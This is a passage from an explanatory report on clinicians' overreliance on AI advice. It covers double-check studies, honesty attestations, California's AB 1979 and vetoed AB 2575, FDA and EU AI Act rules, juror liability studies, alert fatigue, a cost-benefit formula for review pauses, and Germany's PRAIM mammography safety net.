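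For another 1,577 doses, the policy made double-checking optional, and nurses did it about a quarter of the time. The odds of an error were lower with a check (odds ratio 0.71, 0.54 to 0.95), even though almost all of these checks were primed too. Nurses who ask for a check when they don't have to may be unsure about a specific dose and want a real answer. They may also be more careful in general, which would lower the odds of an error even if the checks had no benefit.

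Evidence from elsewhere is no more reassuring. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found 13 studies and concluded that they were insufficient to show that double-checking has an advantage over a single check. Only three reported whether checks were independent or primed. In a simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants completed a median of one of the seven parts of a proper double-check. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the reasons for poor adherence.

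A randomised simulation published in March 2026 finally tested independent checks. In *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepared medicines with errors planted among them, sometimes checking alone and sometimes as an independent pair. Single nurses caught 66.3% of the errors and pairs caught 77.7%. If the two nurses' chances of missing an error had been unrelated, pairs should have caught about 89%:

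1 − (1 − 0.663)² ≈ 0.89

Some of the shortfall must come from errors that are hard for everybody to catch. Another cause appears to be social loafing, in which people try less hard because someone else shares the job. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Adding a second nurse brought no significant improvement for this group. Experienced nurses caught 63.2% of errors alone and 82.5% with an independent second check.

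These findings apply fairly well to AI advice, although reading a drug chart is simpler than making a diagnosis. A doctor who reads the AI's answer before looking at the patient's data is doing a primed check, with the AI in the role of the first nurse. The Sydney study suggests that a rule requiring independent checks will not produce them if people can comply faster by sharing the answer. Another risk is social loafing, in which a doctor looks less closely because the AI has already read the scan or because another doctor will sign after them. Adding a second attestation could therefore make the first one less careful.

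### Signing an honesty statement

A signature might also work by reminding people to be honest, so that a doctor who hasn't done a review hesitates to attest to one. In 2012, a well-known paper reported that people cheated less on a form when they signed a statement of honesty at the top, before filling it in, than when they signed at the bottom. Governments tried the idea, which was attractive because it cost nothing.

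Later experiments did not replicate the 2012 finding. Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, tested 5,794 participants, who could earn more by overstating their results on tasks such as solving word puzzles. Signing first made no difference in any of the six experiments. The team included all five researchers behind the 2012 paper, and one experiment repeated their original laboratory test with 1,235 people instead of 101. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in September 2021 (Mazar, 2023, *Living #100*).

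Kristal and colleagues tested where people sign and caution that they can't say whether signing is better than not signing. The evidence is thin and contradictory. In their dice experiment, where honest reports would have averaged 13, people who signed first reported an average of 14.76 and the rest 14.48. Kristal and colleagues also mention a trial in Guatemala in which an extra signature prompt before a tax form did not increase tax collection, and an American project in which a prompt reportedly raised the sales that vendors declared to the government. In some other laboratory experiments, an honesty pledge reduced cheating compared with no pledge.

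Little of this applies in the clinic. The participants knew the truth and had a reason to lie, whereas a doctor misled by an AI usually believes the wrong answer and can sign in good faith. The experiments are more relevant to a doctor who knows they skipped the review. Moving the attestation from the end of the form to the beginning is unlikely to help that doctor. A commit-first order also changes the sequence, but it does not rely on making anyone feel more honest.

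### What the effective requirements share

The easiest way to satisfy each requirement is a better guide to how well it worked than whether it was specific and colleagues could see the result. The double-checks in Sydney fell short despite having both features. The policy set out exactly what to verify, and a colleague stood beside the nurse, but that colleague was probably just as keen to get back to work.

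| Requirement | Easiest way to satisfy it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve an AI-drafted reply | Press send | Doctors missed two-thirds of wrong drafts |
| Confirm the patient's identity with a click | Click without reading | Odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 16% |
| Re-enter the patient's identity | Recall or look up who the patient is | Odds fell by 40% |
| Justify an antibiotic in writing | Don't prescribe it | Inappropriate prescribing fell by 7 points more than in control practices |
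| Have a second nurse check a medicine | Tell the second nurse what to look for | No clear effect on errors |

Identity re-entry and antibiotic justification both made the careless option at least as much work as the one their designers wanted. The other requirements left a shortcut, and clinicians often took it. This difference in effort could explain the results, but the tasks in the table differ in too many other ways to prove it, and only Adelman and colleagues compared two versions of a requirement in the same trial.

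If this is right, the quickest way to complete an attestation for AI advice should be to look at the patient's data. A clinician can sign a general statement of review faster without looking. A better attestation would ask a radiologist to record, before the AI's reading appears, whether the shoulder joint is aligned. The radiologist could still type "yes" without looking, but random audits would make that riskier.

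The question also has to cover the right finding. Joint alignment is a standard check on a shoulder film, so a form could easily include it, and that might have exposed the missed dislocation. A form is much harder to write for a patient with vague symptoms, because nobody knows in advance which finding will matter. An open question such as "What doesn't fit this diagnosis?" suits that patient better, but a busy doctor can answer "nothing".

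## What do laws require, and who is responsible after sign-off?

Laws on clinical AI are mostly meant to keep clinicians able to question the AI's answer. The phrase "human oversight" tends to blur this ability with actually questioning the answer and with recording that they did. A doctor who has the films, the time and the authority to disagree may still accept the AI's reading without looking. She may also sign a statement that she reviewed films she never opened, and a doctor who does review every film may leave no record of it. The difference matters in California, where legislators began with a duty to make sure that clinicians judge for themselves and ended with a duty to preserve their ability to do so.

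### California's AB 1979

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" whenever a clinical decision support system informs a patient's care. It also prohibits them from using AI to independently perform a clinical function that the law reserves for licensed people, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one.

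According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), a stricter earlier draft, dated 23 April, required the same institutions to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the system's output and that a licensed professional exercised independent judgment "when reviewing and approving a clinical decision" based on that output. Each violation could cost up to $2,500. This wording was a compromise, because an even earlier version that would have barred AI tools from replacing professional judgment had met significant opposition.

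A later analysis by the Medical Board of California shows that by 2 July the duty had changed to taking reasonable steps to protect doctors' ability to judge for themselves. If a doctor approved an AI's diagnosis without thinking about it, the hospital would have failed in its duty under the April draft, however good its arrangements were. Under the enacted law, the hospital has complied if it took reasonable steps to leave the doctor free to judge.

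Legislators also narrowed what the law covers. The April draft's definition of clinical decisions included patient education, handoffs between professionals and other documents that need clinical expertise. The enacted law applies to AI that aids decisions about the timing of care, diagnosis or treatment. It exempts automated documentation and messages that involve no professional judgment. Legislators also removed the $2,500 penalty.

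Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) summarises AB 1979 as a duty to take reasonable steps to ensure that a provider "exercises" independent judgment. That wording is closer to the April draft than to the law, and a hospital that relied on it might think it had to prove what its doctors were thinking.

### The nurses' case and the hospitals' case

The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill. Its president, Sandy Reding, says in National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* that nurses are the last line of defence for patients and catch errors every day that would otherwise reach them. She also says employers want machines to overrule nurses and want nurses to keep quiet about it. The bill's author, Assemblymember Mia Bonta, argues that health care should not rely exclusively on AI to work faster and more cheaply.

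Bonta also cited the vignette study in which systematically biased AI models lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy from 73% to 62%, and concluded that a human in the loop is "not a panacea". The study is good evidence that bad advice misleads clinicians, but it is awkward support for AB 1979 as enacted. The law protects clinicians' ability to reject a model's answer, and the clinicians in the study did worse even though they had that ability.

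The hospitals objected mainly to the word "ensure". In *Vote NO on AB 1979*, a letter to legislators for the California Hospital Association, Farouk (2026) wrote that the draft made hospitals legally responsible for something "only the individual practitioner can actually do or fail to do". He also complained that the definitions covered almost everything clinicians do with software, including ordinary alerts in the record, scores that predict deterioration, and discharge summaries drafted by an ambient scribe. California requires hospitals to share records electronically, using software that sorts and prioritises information, and he feared that hospitals would have to prove that clinicians weren't relying solely on that software.

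As Farouk says, a hospital can't make a doctor think, but it does decide how many cases the doctor gets, what the screen shows first and whether disagreeing takes one click or ten. These choices affect how often doctors think. A duty covering them would have answered his objection without giving up on actual review. The legislature instead chose a duty that a hospital can fulfil but that requires less of everyone. The California Hospital Association's *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)* (2026) lists the association's final position as neutral.

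Besides hospitals, the Medical Board's list of opponents to the April draft included the California Medical Association, the electronic health record company Epic, and the health system Kaiser Permanente. The association, which represents doctors, wanted amendments. The Board took no side, though its staff called the goal of keeping AI from replacing clinical judgment "laudable".

### What the enacted text leaves open

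AB 1979 does not define "reasonable steps" or "independent professional judgment". It sets no minimum review time, does not require anyone to record a review, and does not mention batch approval, in which a clinician accepts many AI outputs with one action. Regulators or courts will have to decide how it applies to very short reviews, batch approvals and unrecorded reviews.

In a hypothetical case, a hospital gives a doctor half an hour to review 60 AI-drafted assessments, or 30 seconds each. The nurses who reviewed the AI phone calls described earlier took about nine minutes per patient, and at that pace 60 reviews would take almost nine hours. The tasks differ, and some assessments may need only a glance. The hospital could argue that the doctor retains her judgment because she can open and reject any assessment, but a regulator could reasonably conclude that she has no practical ability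 to exercise her right to disagree.

The ban on AI performing clinical functions "independently" might also cover the worst kinds of batch approval. If a doctor approves 60 diagnoses without reading them, the AI arguably made the diagnoses and the doctor only signed them. A hospital would reply that a licensed person took the final step. The text supports either reading. The April draft would have been clearer because it required judgment at the moment of approval.

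How the law applies to ambient scribes is also uncertain. The law exempts documentation that involves no professional judgment, and turning a conversation into a note may seem to fit that exemption. But a scribe that selects symptoms for the summary, or proposes an assessment and plan, does some of the analysis behind the diagnosis.

The law places the duty on the institution, but enforcement is clearest for individual physicians, who answer to the state's two medical boards. A licensing board can seek an injunction if a violation amounts to practising without a licence, and the law preserves remedies that already exist elsewhere. It sets no penalty of its own for a hospital that gives its doctors too little time.

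A cautious hospital may respond by having its clinicians attest to every review. Those attestations would be poor evidence of compliance, which depends on what the hospital did to protect clinicians' judgment. Better evidence would be staffing records, a written right to override the AI, and a count of how often clinicians did so.

### The vetoed bill on overrides and liability

A companion bill, AB 2575, aimed to protect workers who override AI, set rules for telling workers when AI is in use, and hold the companies and institutions that build and deploy it responsible, according to the California Nurses Association's *A.B. 2575* (2026). According to LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026), the Senate refused to pass the bill on 28 August but agreed to reconsider it, and the bill later passed both houses.

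Newsom vetoed it for two reasons, according to Holland & Knight. He considered the bill's "solely based on" standard of evidence impractical, and he thought the state's labor commissioner, who would have heard the complaints, lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. He commended the bill's goals and urged legislators to return to them.

According to an analysis from the California Legislature, an employer could not have punished a worker "based solely on" overriding the AI or relying on it. The word "solely" creates a difficulty for both sides. Suppose a hospital disciplines a nurse who overrode a sepsis alert and was also late with two other patients. She would have to show that the lateness played no part, the hospital would have to show that it did, and the commissioner would have to decide whether overriding the alert was good nursing.

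The other half of AB 2575 would have barred developers and hospitals from arguing that a clinician's failure to override an AI tool was a "superseding cause" of a patient's injury. A superseding cause is a later event so important that it breaks the link between the defendant's own mistake and the injury. Because the bill was vetoed, defendants can still try this argument. California already bars a different defence, according to CalMatters' summary of the bill: defendants who developed, modified or used an AI can't argue that it caused the harm autonomously.

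Neither of the reported reasons for the veto concerned this part of the bill, and the veto doesn't mean that the defence will succeed. Courts generally don't treat a later mistake as a superseding cause if it was foreseeable, and researchers have repeatedly shown that clinicians miss errors in AI advice. In one simulation, doctors missed two-thirds of the wrong drafts they were given, so a developer would struggle to argue that such a mistake was unforeseeable.

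On the same day, Newsom vetoed another bill, SB 903, which would have required licensed professionals to review and approve AI-generated diagnoses, treatment plans, triage and other therapeutic decisions in psychotherapy. National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* (2026) reports that opponents objected because clinicians would have to keep signing off on AI activity even when it was routine. Newsom found the bill too broad but invited a narrower one.

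### FDA guidance on independent review

In federal law, a clinician's ability to review helps decide whether software counts as a medical device at all. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices, and in 2016 Congress excluded some decision support software from that category. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's final guidance on the exclusion. The current text dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version issued on 6 January, which had in turn replaced guidance from 2022. FDA (2026) lists four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

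1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single test result or a guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or offers recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

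The algorithm in the shoulder case analyzed radiographs, so it would fail the first condition and count as a device in the United States, however well its output was explained. The tool in the invented heart failure case used past diagnoses, blood results and a triage note, so whether it counted as a device would probably depend on the other conditions, especially the fourth.

To meet the fourth condition, software has to give the clinician enough information to judge the recommendation. Mondaq's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, a law firm's summary of the 6 January version, lists the intended use and users, the inputs and their quality, and a plain-language account of the methods, data sources, validation and limitations. The output should also include context about the particular patient. In the heart failure case, such context could have shown the doctor at once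 that the tool had no data from after the first dose of diuretic.

The January revision made the condition easier to meet. According to Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026), a summary of the software's general approach is enough if it lets the intended user understand the basis of the recommendation. Under the 2022 guidance, software for time-critical decisions generally counted as a device. FDA now considers time pressure, along with how automated the software is, when it judges whether a clinician can independently review the basis of a recommendation, according to the National Law Review. The concern is automation bias, since a clinician in a hurry has no time to weigh other information.

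Timing can still determine whether FDA intends to enforce its device rules. In one of the agency's examples, it does not intend to enforce them against certain software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it remains a device under FDA's oversight.

The guidance is not binding, and it concerns the design and intended use of software, so a doctor does not breach it by accepting every recommendation unread. This makes the fourth condition a weak safeguard on its own, because software that meets all four conditions can enter clinical use without FDA review as a device, and the clinician's judgment has to make up for part of the missing review. The experiments in which people followed wrong advice despite seeing an explanation are a reason to worry about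 this arrangement.

Federal officials are also considering rules for devices that use generative AI. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts have raised concerns about the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

### The EU, the Joint Commission and other states

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These articles divide the work more sensibly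 than AB 1979 does, because the hospital must provide people who can question the system and the company must design it to allow that.

Even so, the Act does not generally require a clinician to review each output. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, the Act normally requires two competent people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it, but it has no similar rule for diagnoses. The Act also requires automatic logs, which can show what the system did but not whether a doctor thought about the output.

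Hospitals will have to wait for these protections. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, including the triage of emergency patients, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

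The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025, titled *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It addresses the organisation more than the individual doctor. Its seven elements are governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training. A hospital that followed it would learn more about its tools' errors than any one clinician could, but would still have to decide when someone must review an output.

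Texas SB 1188, in force since September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnostic purposes only if they review all records created with it, in a manner consistent with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. They must also tell patients that they use AI. The duty falls on the practitioner, so a doctor whose hospital allows too little time for review must either break the law or fall behind. Illinois similarly requires a licensed professional to review and approve any therapy treatment plan that AI generates.

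Insurers face a separate set of rules, and several states prohibit health plans from using AI to make clinical decisions without a clinician's involvement.

| Rule | Ability to review | Actual review | Record of the review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California AB 1979 | Institution must take reasonable steps to protect it | Not required | Not required |
| FDA guidance | Software must be intended to allow it if it is to escape device rules | Not required | Not required |
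| EU AI Act | Company must design for it, and the user organisation must assign capable people | General oversight, not a check of every output | System logs only |
| Texas SB 1188 | Assumed | Practitioner must review AI-created records | No separate attestation in the statute |

Other laws may still require a clinician to review the AI's output. In California, physicians must meet the standard of care, which the Medical Board describes as the skill, knowledge and care that reasonably careful physicians would use in the same circumstances. A doctor who accepts an AI's diagnosis unread could fall short of that standard without breaching AB 1979.

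### Does signing shift responsibility to the doctor?

A signature identifies who accepted the AI's advice, but it does not settle who should pay for the harm if the advice was wrong. An injured patient may have a claim against the doctor for careless treatment, against the hospital for its own failings or those of its staff, and against the developer for a defective product. Each has a reason to blame the others, and the doctor is the easiest to blame because her name is on the report.

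Toro-Tobon and colleagues argued in the BMJ in May 2026 that putting a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility from developers to doctors. Their thyroid case shows how this can happen unintentionally. If the endocrinologist accepts a false alarm or overrides a correct warning, the developer's tool contributes to the mistake, but the endocrinologist makes the final decision.

In the example of Dr B, each of the six wrong reports he signed involved both an error by the AI and his failure to catch it, but his signature records only his part. If the developer could always use that signature to deflect responsibility, it would have less reason to halve the AI's errors, even though doing so would halve the number of errors reaching patients if Dr B kept accepting the same share of them.

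There is still a good case for leaving much of the responsibility with clinicians. They can examine the patient and ask questions, so they may find a swollen calf that isn't in the software's data. California allows only licensed humans to practise medicine, and a board can discipline a doctor or take away her licence, which it can't do to an algorithm. Patients also benefit when one identifiable person must answer for the decision, because they don't have to find out which part of a complicated product failed. If doctors could escape blame by pointing to the AI, some would probably check it less.

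These arguments are strongest where the doctor could realistically have caught the error. They give little reason to blame a doctor for missing a bias that appears only across thousands of patients, or one wrong sentence in 60 assessments she had half an hour to approve. It seems fairer to divide responsibility according to what each party controls. The developer controls how the system works and how honestly to describe its errors. The hospital chooses the tool, monitors it and sets the workload. The clinician examines the patient and makes the final decision.

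Another California law signed on 30 September, SB 503, takes a step in this direction. It concerns biased effects of clinical decision support systems. According to Holland & Knight, developers will have to document training data, performance, foreseeable risks and bias evaluations, and deployers will have to monitor the systems' effects and address problems. These duties fall on the organisations with enough data to carry them out. The Lancet Viewpoint proposes going further by moving liability itself from clinicians to organisations.

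In the shoulder case, the dislocation was visible on the first films, so the radiologist had a fair chance to catch it and should carry part of the blame. The developer's share depends partly on whether it claimed the algorithm could detect dislocations or only fractures. If the hospital knew that emergency doctors and surgeons would act on the report without looking at the films, it had reason to make sure the first reading was thorough. An attestation by the radiologist would have been evidence on only one of these points.

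### How jurors judge doctors who follow or override AI

American juries decide many malpractice cases, so their attitudes influence which choice feels safer to a doctor. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge one of four scenarios. In each, an AI recommended standard or nonstandard treatment, a physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the decision harmed the patient. Participants judged physicians more favourably for accepting advice to give standard care, but rejecting nonstandard advice and giving standard care brought no similar protection.

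Doctors might conclude from this that agreeing with the AI is rarely riskier in court than disagreeing with it. That would encourage overreliance, particularly when the AI recommends ordinary treatment for a patient who needs something else.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 adults to consider a radiologist sued for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. In the brain bleed case, about 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI, 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed, and about 73% when the AI had found it.

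So overriding an AI that turns out to be right looks bad to jurors, and agreeing with one that turns out to be wrong gives the doctor little protection. These jurors judged only cases in which a patient had been harmed, so they never saw the same radiologist correctly dismiss a false alarm. A doctor who never dismissed false alarms would send many healthy people for further tests.

Information about the AI's errors can partly correct this. When participants learned how often the AI raised false alarms, the share who sided with the patient in the brain bleed case, where the doctor overrode the AI, fell from about 73% to about half. The effect was much smaller in the lung cancer case. A hospital that measures its tool's false alarms could therefore help defend a doctor who reasonably overrode it, although the patient's lawyers could use the same records to argue that the hospital should have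 replaced the tool.

Participants in both experiments read short summaries, heard no opposing experts and did not deliberate as a jury, so the percentages don't predict verdicts. Neither experiment varied whether the doctor had signed an attestation. An attestation of independent review might reassure jurors if the record also contained the doctor's own findings, entered before the AI's answer appeared. If the computer's log showed that she had signed four seconds after opening the file, the patient's lawyer could cite the attestation as a false statement.

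## What do pauses cost, and which cases justify one?

A pause takes time and interrupts the clinician's other work. If pauses come too often, clinicians learn to click through them. A pause can also delay treatment, make clinicians reject correct advice, or lead to unnecessary tests, as may have happened in the Michigan study. Every pause uses staff time, but a pause prevents overreliance only when the AI is wrong and the clinician would otherwise have accepted its advice.

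A doctor who sees 25 patients a day and spends two minutes on a checklist for each loses 50 minutes, enough time to see several more patients. Delay and habituation are harder to measure, and most of the evidence about them comes from older drug alerts.

### The halted trial of a drug alert

*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial in two University of Pennsylvania hospitals. Patients who take warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists already phoned clinicians who ordered both drugs, but some clinicians still prescribed them together. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 resident doctors and nurse practitioners either to keep this arrangement or to face an alert that blocked the second drug. To get past the alert, a clinician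 had to stop the first drug, phone the pharmacy, or state that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia.

Clinicians responded to 57% of the 194 alerts as the researchers wanted, by not reordering the blocked drug within ten minutes. In the control group, the figure was 13.5% of 148 similar orders. But four patients in the alert group missed treatment they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, two went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days, and a critically ill patient did not get the antibiotic to prevent infection. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. The university's ethics board stopped the trial anyway, though it had earlier doubted whether it was ethical to deny the control group an alert that seemed bound to work.

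The alerts involved only 52 patients, so if all four were among them, about one in 13 missed needed treatment. Nobody had counted how many bleeds the alert prevented, and Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms. The trial's measure of success made the problem harder to see, because it counted as a success when a clinician gave up on a drug the patient needed.

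A pause after AI advice could cause the same kind of delay. A doctor who leaves an order unfinished to look something up may be called to another patient and forget to come back. Software that interrupts an order should therefore keep that order visible until someone completes or cancels it.

Most alerts do better than this one. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all the alerts improved prescribing and most studies with data on patient outcomes also reported a benefit. Another exception was an alert meant to shorten preventive antibiotic courses in heart surgery. Surgical infections rose after it was introduced.

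Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018) use a narrower definition of hard stops than the one used so far in their review, *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*. It covers only alerts that forbid an action or require a third party to permit it, so it would exclude the prompt to re-enter a patient's identity, which clinicians could complete alone. According to TechTarget, the reviewers think hard stops have an important role but want hospitals to involve users in the design and look carefully for harm. One reviewed study suggested that clinicians accepted its hard stops because there were few of them.

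Strom would reserve hard stops for situations with no alternative. His example in HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good* (CPOE is software for ordering drugs and tests) is a doctor who prescribes isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman. The software can identify this order as a mistake with near certainty. A pause after AI advice is different because nobody knows whether the advice is right when the pause starts.

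### Alert fatigue

The Pennsylvania alert worked best in its first three months and steadily less well after that, although the two groups still differed at the end. Clinicians may have got used to it. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false alarms make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also miss correct alerts, and cites override rates above 90%. Healthcare Dive reports a study of a large teaching hospital where clinicians overrode nearly three-quarters of inpatient drug alerts. Of those overrides, 40% were inappropriate, so clinicians wrongly dismissed about 30% of all the alerts.

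Some overrides are sensible. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers 1,243 appearances of an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode 59.6% of them and postponed another 14.6% to the next visit. Their most common reason for overriding was that they would measure the blood pressure again, which is often the right step before changing a patient's drugs. The list of reasons can't show whether they did, so a high override rate may reflect careful clinicians, careless clinicians or a poor alert.

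Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts. *How One Hospital Reduced EMR Alerts by 52%* (Children's Hospital Association, 2026) reports that staff at Valley Children's Healthcare were closing pop-ups in the electronic medical record (EMR) almost by reflex, and that many of the pop-ups contained information they already knew. The hospital cut the number of alerts by about half. Fewer alerts should make the remaining ones easier to notice, but the reduction alone is not evidence that clinicians made fewer mistakes.

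A pause after every piece of AI advice would probably become a habit in the same way. If the AI errs in 5% of cases, a doctor who reviews its advice perfectly will find nothing wrong in 19 pauses out of 20. After a few weeks, she has good reason to expect the next pause to be pointless. The pause then takes nearly as long as before but catches fewer errors.

### A formula for the net benefit

The benefit and the costs can go into one formula. For a single case, the expected net benefit of a pause is

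*e*(*a*₀ − *a*₁)*H* − (1 − *e*)(*r*₁ − *r*₀)*L* − *c*

where

- *e* is the chance that the AI's advice is wrong;
- *a*₀ and *a*₁ are the shares of wrong advice that clinicians accept without and with the pause (overreliance);
- *r*₀ and *r*₁ are the shares of right advice that they reject without and with the pause (underreliance);
- *H* is the average harm from accepting wrong advice;
- *L* is the average harm from rejecting right advice;
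- *c* is the cost of the pause itself, including the clinician's time and any harm from delay.

The first term is the harm the pause prevents, and the second is the harm it adds. *H*, *L* and *c* must be in the same unit, so a hospital has to decide how much a doctor's time is worth compared with a patient's injury. *H* should also account for clinicians who reject wrong advice but then make a different mistake, as many participants did in the nutrition experiment.

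In an invented example, an AI gives advice in 1,000 cases and errs in 5% of them. A two-minute pause lowers overreliance from 60% to 40% and raises underreliance from 5% to 7%. The hospital can also pick out 100 cases in which the AI errs 30% of the time.

| | All 1,000 cases | The 100 flagged cases | The other 900 cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cases with wrong advice | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Errors the pause stops | 10 | 6 | 4 |
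| Wrong rejections it adds | 19 | 1.4 | 17.6 |
| Clinicians' time | 33 hours | 3.3 hours | 30 hours |

Pausing on every case prevents ten wrong acceptances of AI advice but adds 19 wrong rejections. Even ignoring the time this takes, it would help patients only if accepting wrong advice did at least 1.9 times as much harm as rejecting right advice. Pausing only on the flagged cases prevents six wrong acceptances, adds one or two wrong rejections, and takes a tenth of the time.

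The last column shows what the hospital gains by extending the pause to the 900 cases that weren't flagged. Suppose accepting wrong advice is five times as harmful as rejecting right advice (*H* = 5*L*). In the flagged cases, the pause prevents 30*L* of harm and adds 1.4*L*, a net gain of 28.6*L* for 3.3 hours of work. In the other 900, it prevents 20*L* and adds 17.6*L*, a net gain of only 2.4*L* for 30 hours. Clinicians would almost certainly do more good by spending those 30 hours with patients.

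These results depend on how well the flag picks out errors. If the hospital chose 100 cases at random, they would contain about five errors, and the pause would stop one. The example also assumes that clinicians react to a pause the same way whether or not the case is flagged. They might take a rare pause more seriously, which would help, but they might also treat the flag as a sign that the advice is wrong. If underreliance in the flagged cases rose from 5% to 15%, the pause would add seven wrong rejections and stop six errors.

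### Four possible triggers

A hospital could require a pause when the clinician and the AI disagree, when either is uncertain, when a mistake would cause severe harm, or when the patient is at high risk of a diagnostic error.

Disagreement between the clinician and the AI is a strong sign that something is wrong. Dr A, the careful reader in the earlier example, disagreed with the AI on 18 of 100 scans. The AI was wrong on nine of those 18, an error rate of 50%, compared with 10% overall. Using disagreement to trigger a pause requires the clinician to record a judgment before seeing the AI's answer, and it misses every case in which both make the same mistake.

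Uncertainty on the part of either the AI or the clinician can justify a pause. The AI can report low confidence, or several models can rate the same advice, as with the traffic light in the Lahore trial of warning cues. Such a signal is useful only if the AI is wrong more often when its stated confidence is low, which the hospital has to check on its own cases. Clinicians' doubt is also worth acting on, but they tend to lose it when they and the AI agree.

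Severity raises *H*, and using it to decide which cases need a pause doesn't require knowing how likely the AI is to be wrong in a particular case. With the rates in the example, and ignoring time, if the two kinds of harm are equal, a pause is worthwhile when the AI errs in more than about 9% of cases. If accepting wrong advice is 20 times as harmful as rejecting right advice, an error rate above about 0.5% is enough. A surgeon about to remove an organ because of an AI's reading therefore has reason to pause even if the AI is very accurate. When rejecting right advice is the more dangerous mistake, as when the AI recommends urgent treatment for a severe infection, the error rate must be higher to justify a pause.

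A patient's risk can raise both *e* and *H*. When a patient is confused or speaks a different language from the staff, the record is likely to be incomplete, so an AI that works from it has less information.

### The safety net in German breast screening

The German PRAIM study shows how a prompt based on disagreement works in practice. It covered 461,818 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023 (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms. If either saw something suspicious, they discussed the case with a senior colleague and decided whether to call the woman back for more tests.

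The AI tags examinations that look clearly unsuspicious as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. When it rates an examination highly suspicious, it shows an alert only if the radiologist has read the images without help and called them unsuspicious. The alert marks the suspicious area, and the radiologist has to look again and accept or reject the suggestion. Eisemann and colleagues call this the safety net.

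Among the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the AI software, the alert appeared in 2,233 examinations, fewer than one in 100. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, which led to 541 women being called back and 204 cancer diagnoses. This yield of one cancer for every 11 alerts is far better than clinicians get from most pop-up alerts, though some of the 204 cancers would have been found anyway because the second radiologist had spotted them. Radiologists rejected more than half the alerts, so they weren't simply deferring to the software, but some of the women whose alerts they rejected may also have had cancer.

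The median reading time was 99 seconds for an examination with an alert and 30 seconds for one that the AI had not classified. If the alert accounted for the whole difference, 2,233 alerts added about 43 hours of reading time, or 13 minutes for each cancer found. Adding 69 seconds to every examination in the group would have taken about 5,000 hours. These estimates are rough because medians are not averages, and suspicious images take longer to read anyway.

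With AI support, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, a relative increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They called back slightly fewer women. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI, so women were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for who read the images and what the AI predicted, but other differences may remain. Some of the researchers work for Vara, the company that makes the software. The overall result can't show how much the alert contributed, because the radiologists who saw it also saw the "normal" tags.

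The safety net mainly catches the radiologist's mistakes, while a safeguard against overreliance has to catch the AI's. Its timing could still help, because the software interrupts only after the radiologist has judged the images, and only when the AI's result strongly conflicts with that judgment. A hospital could reverse the arrangement and require a second look before anyone acts on a finding that only the AI reported.

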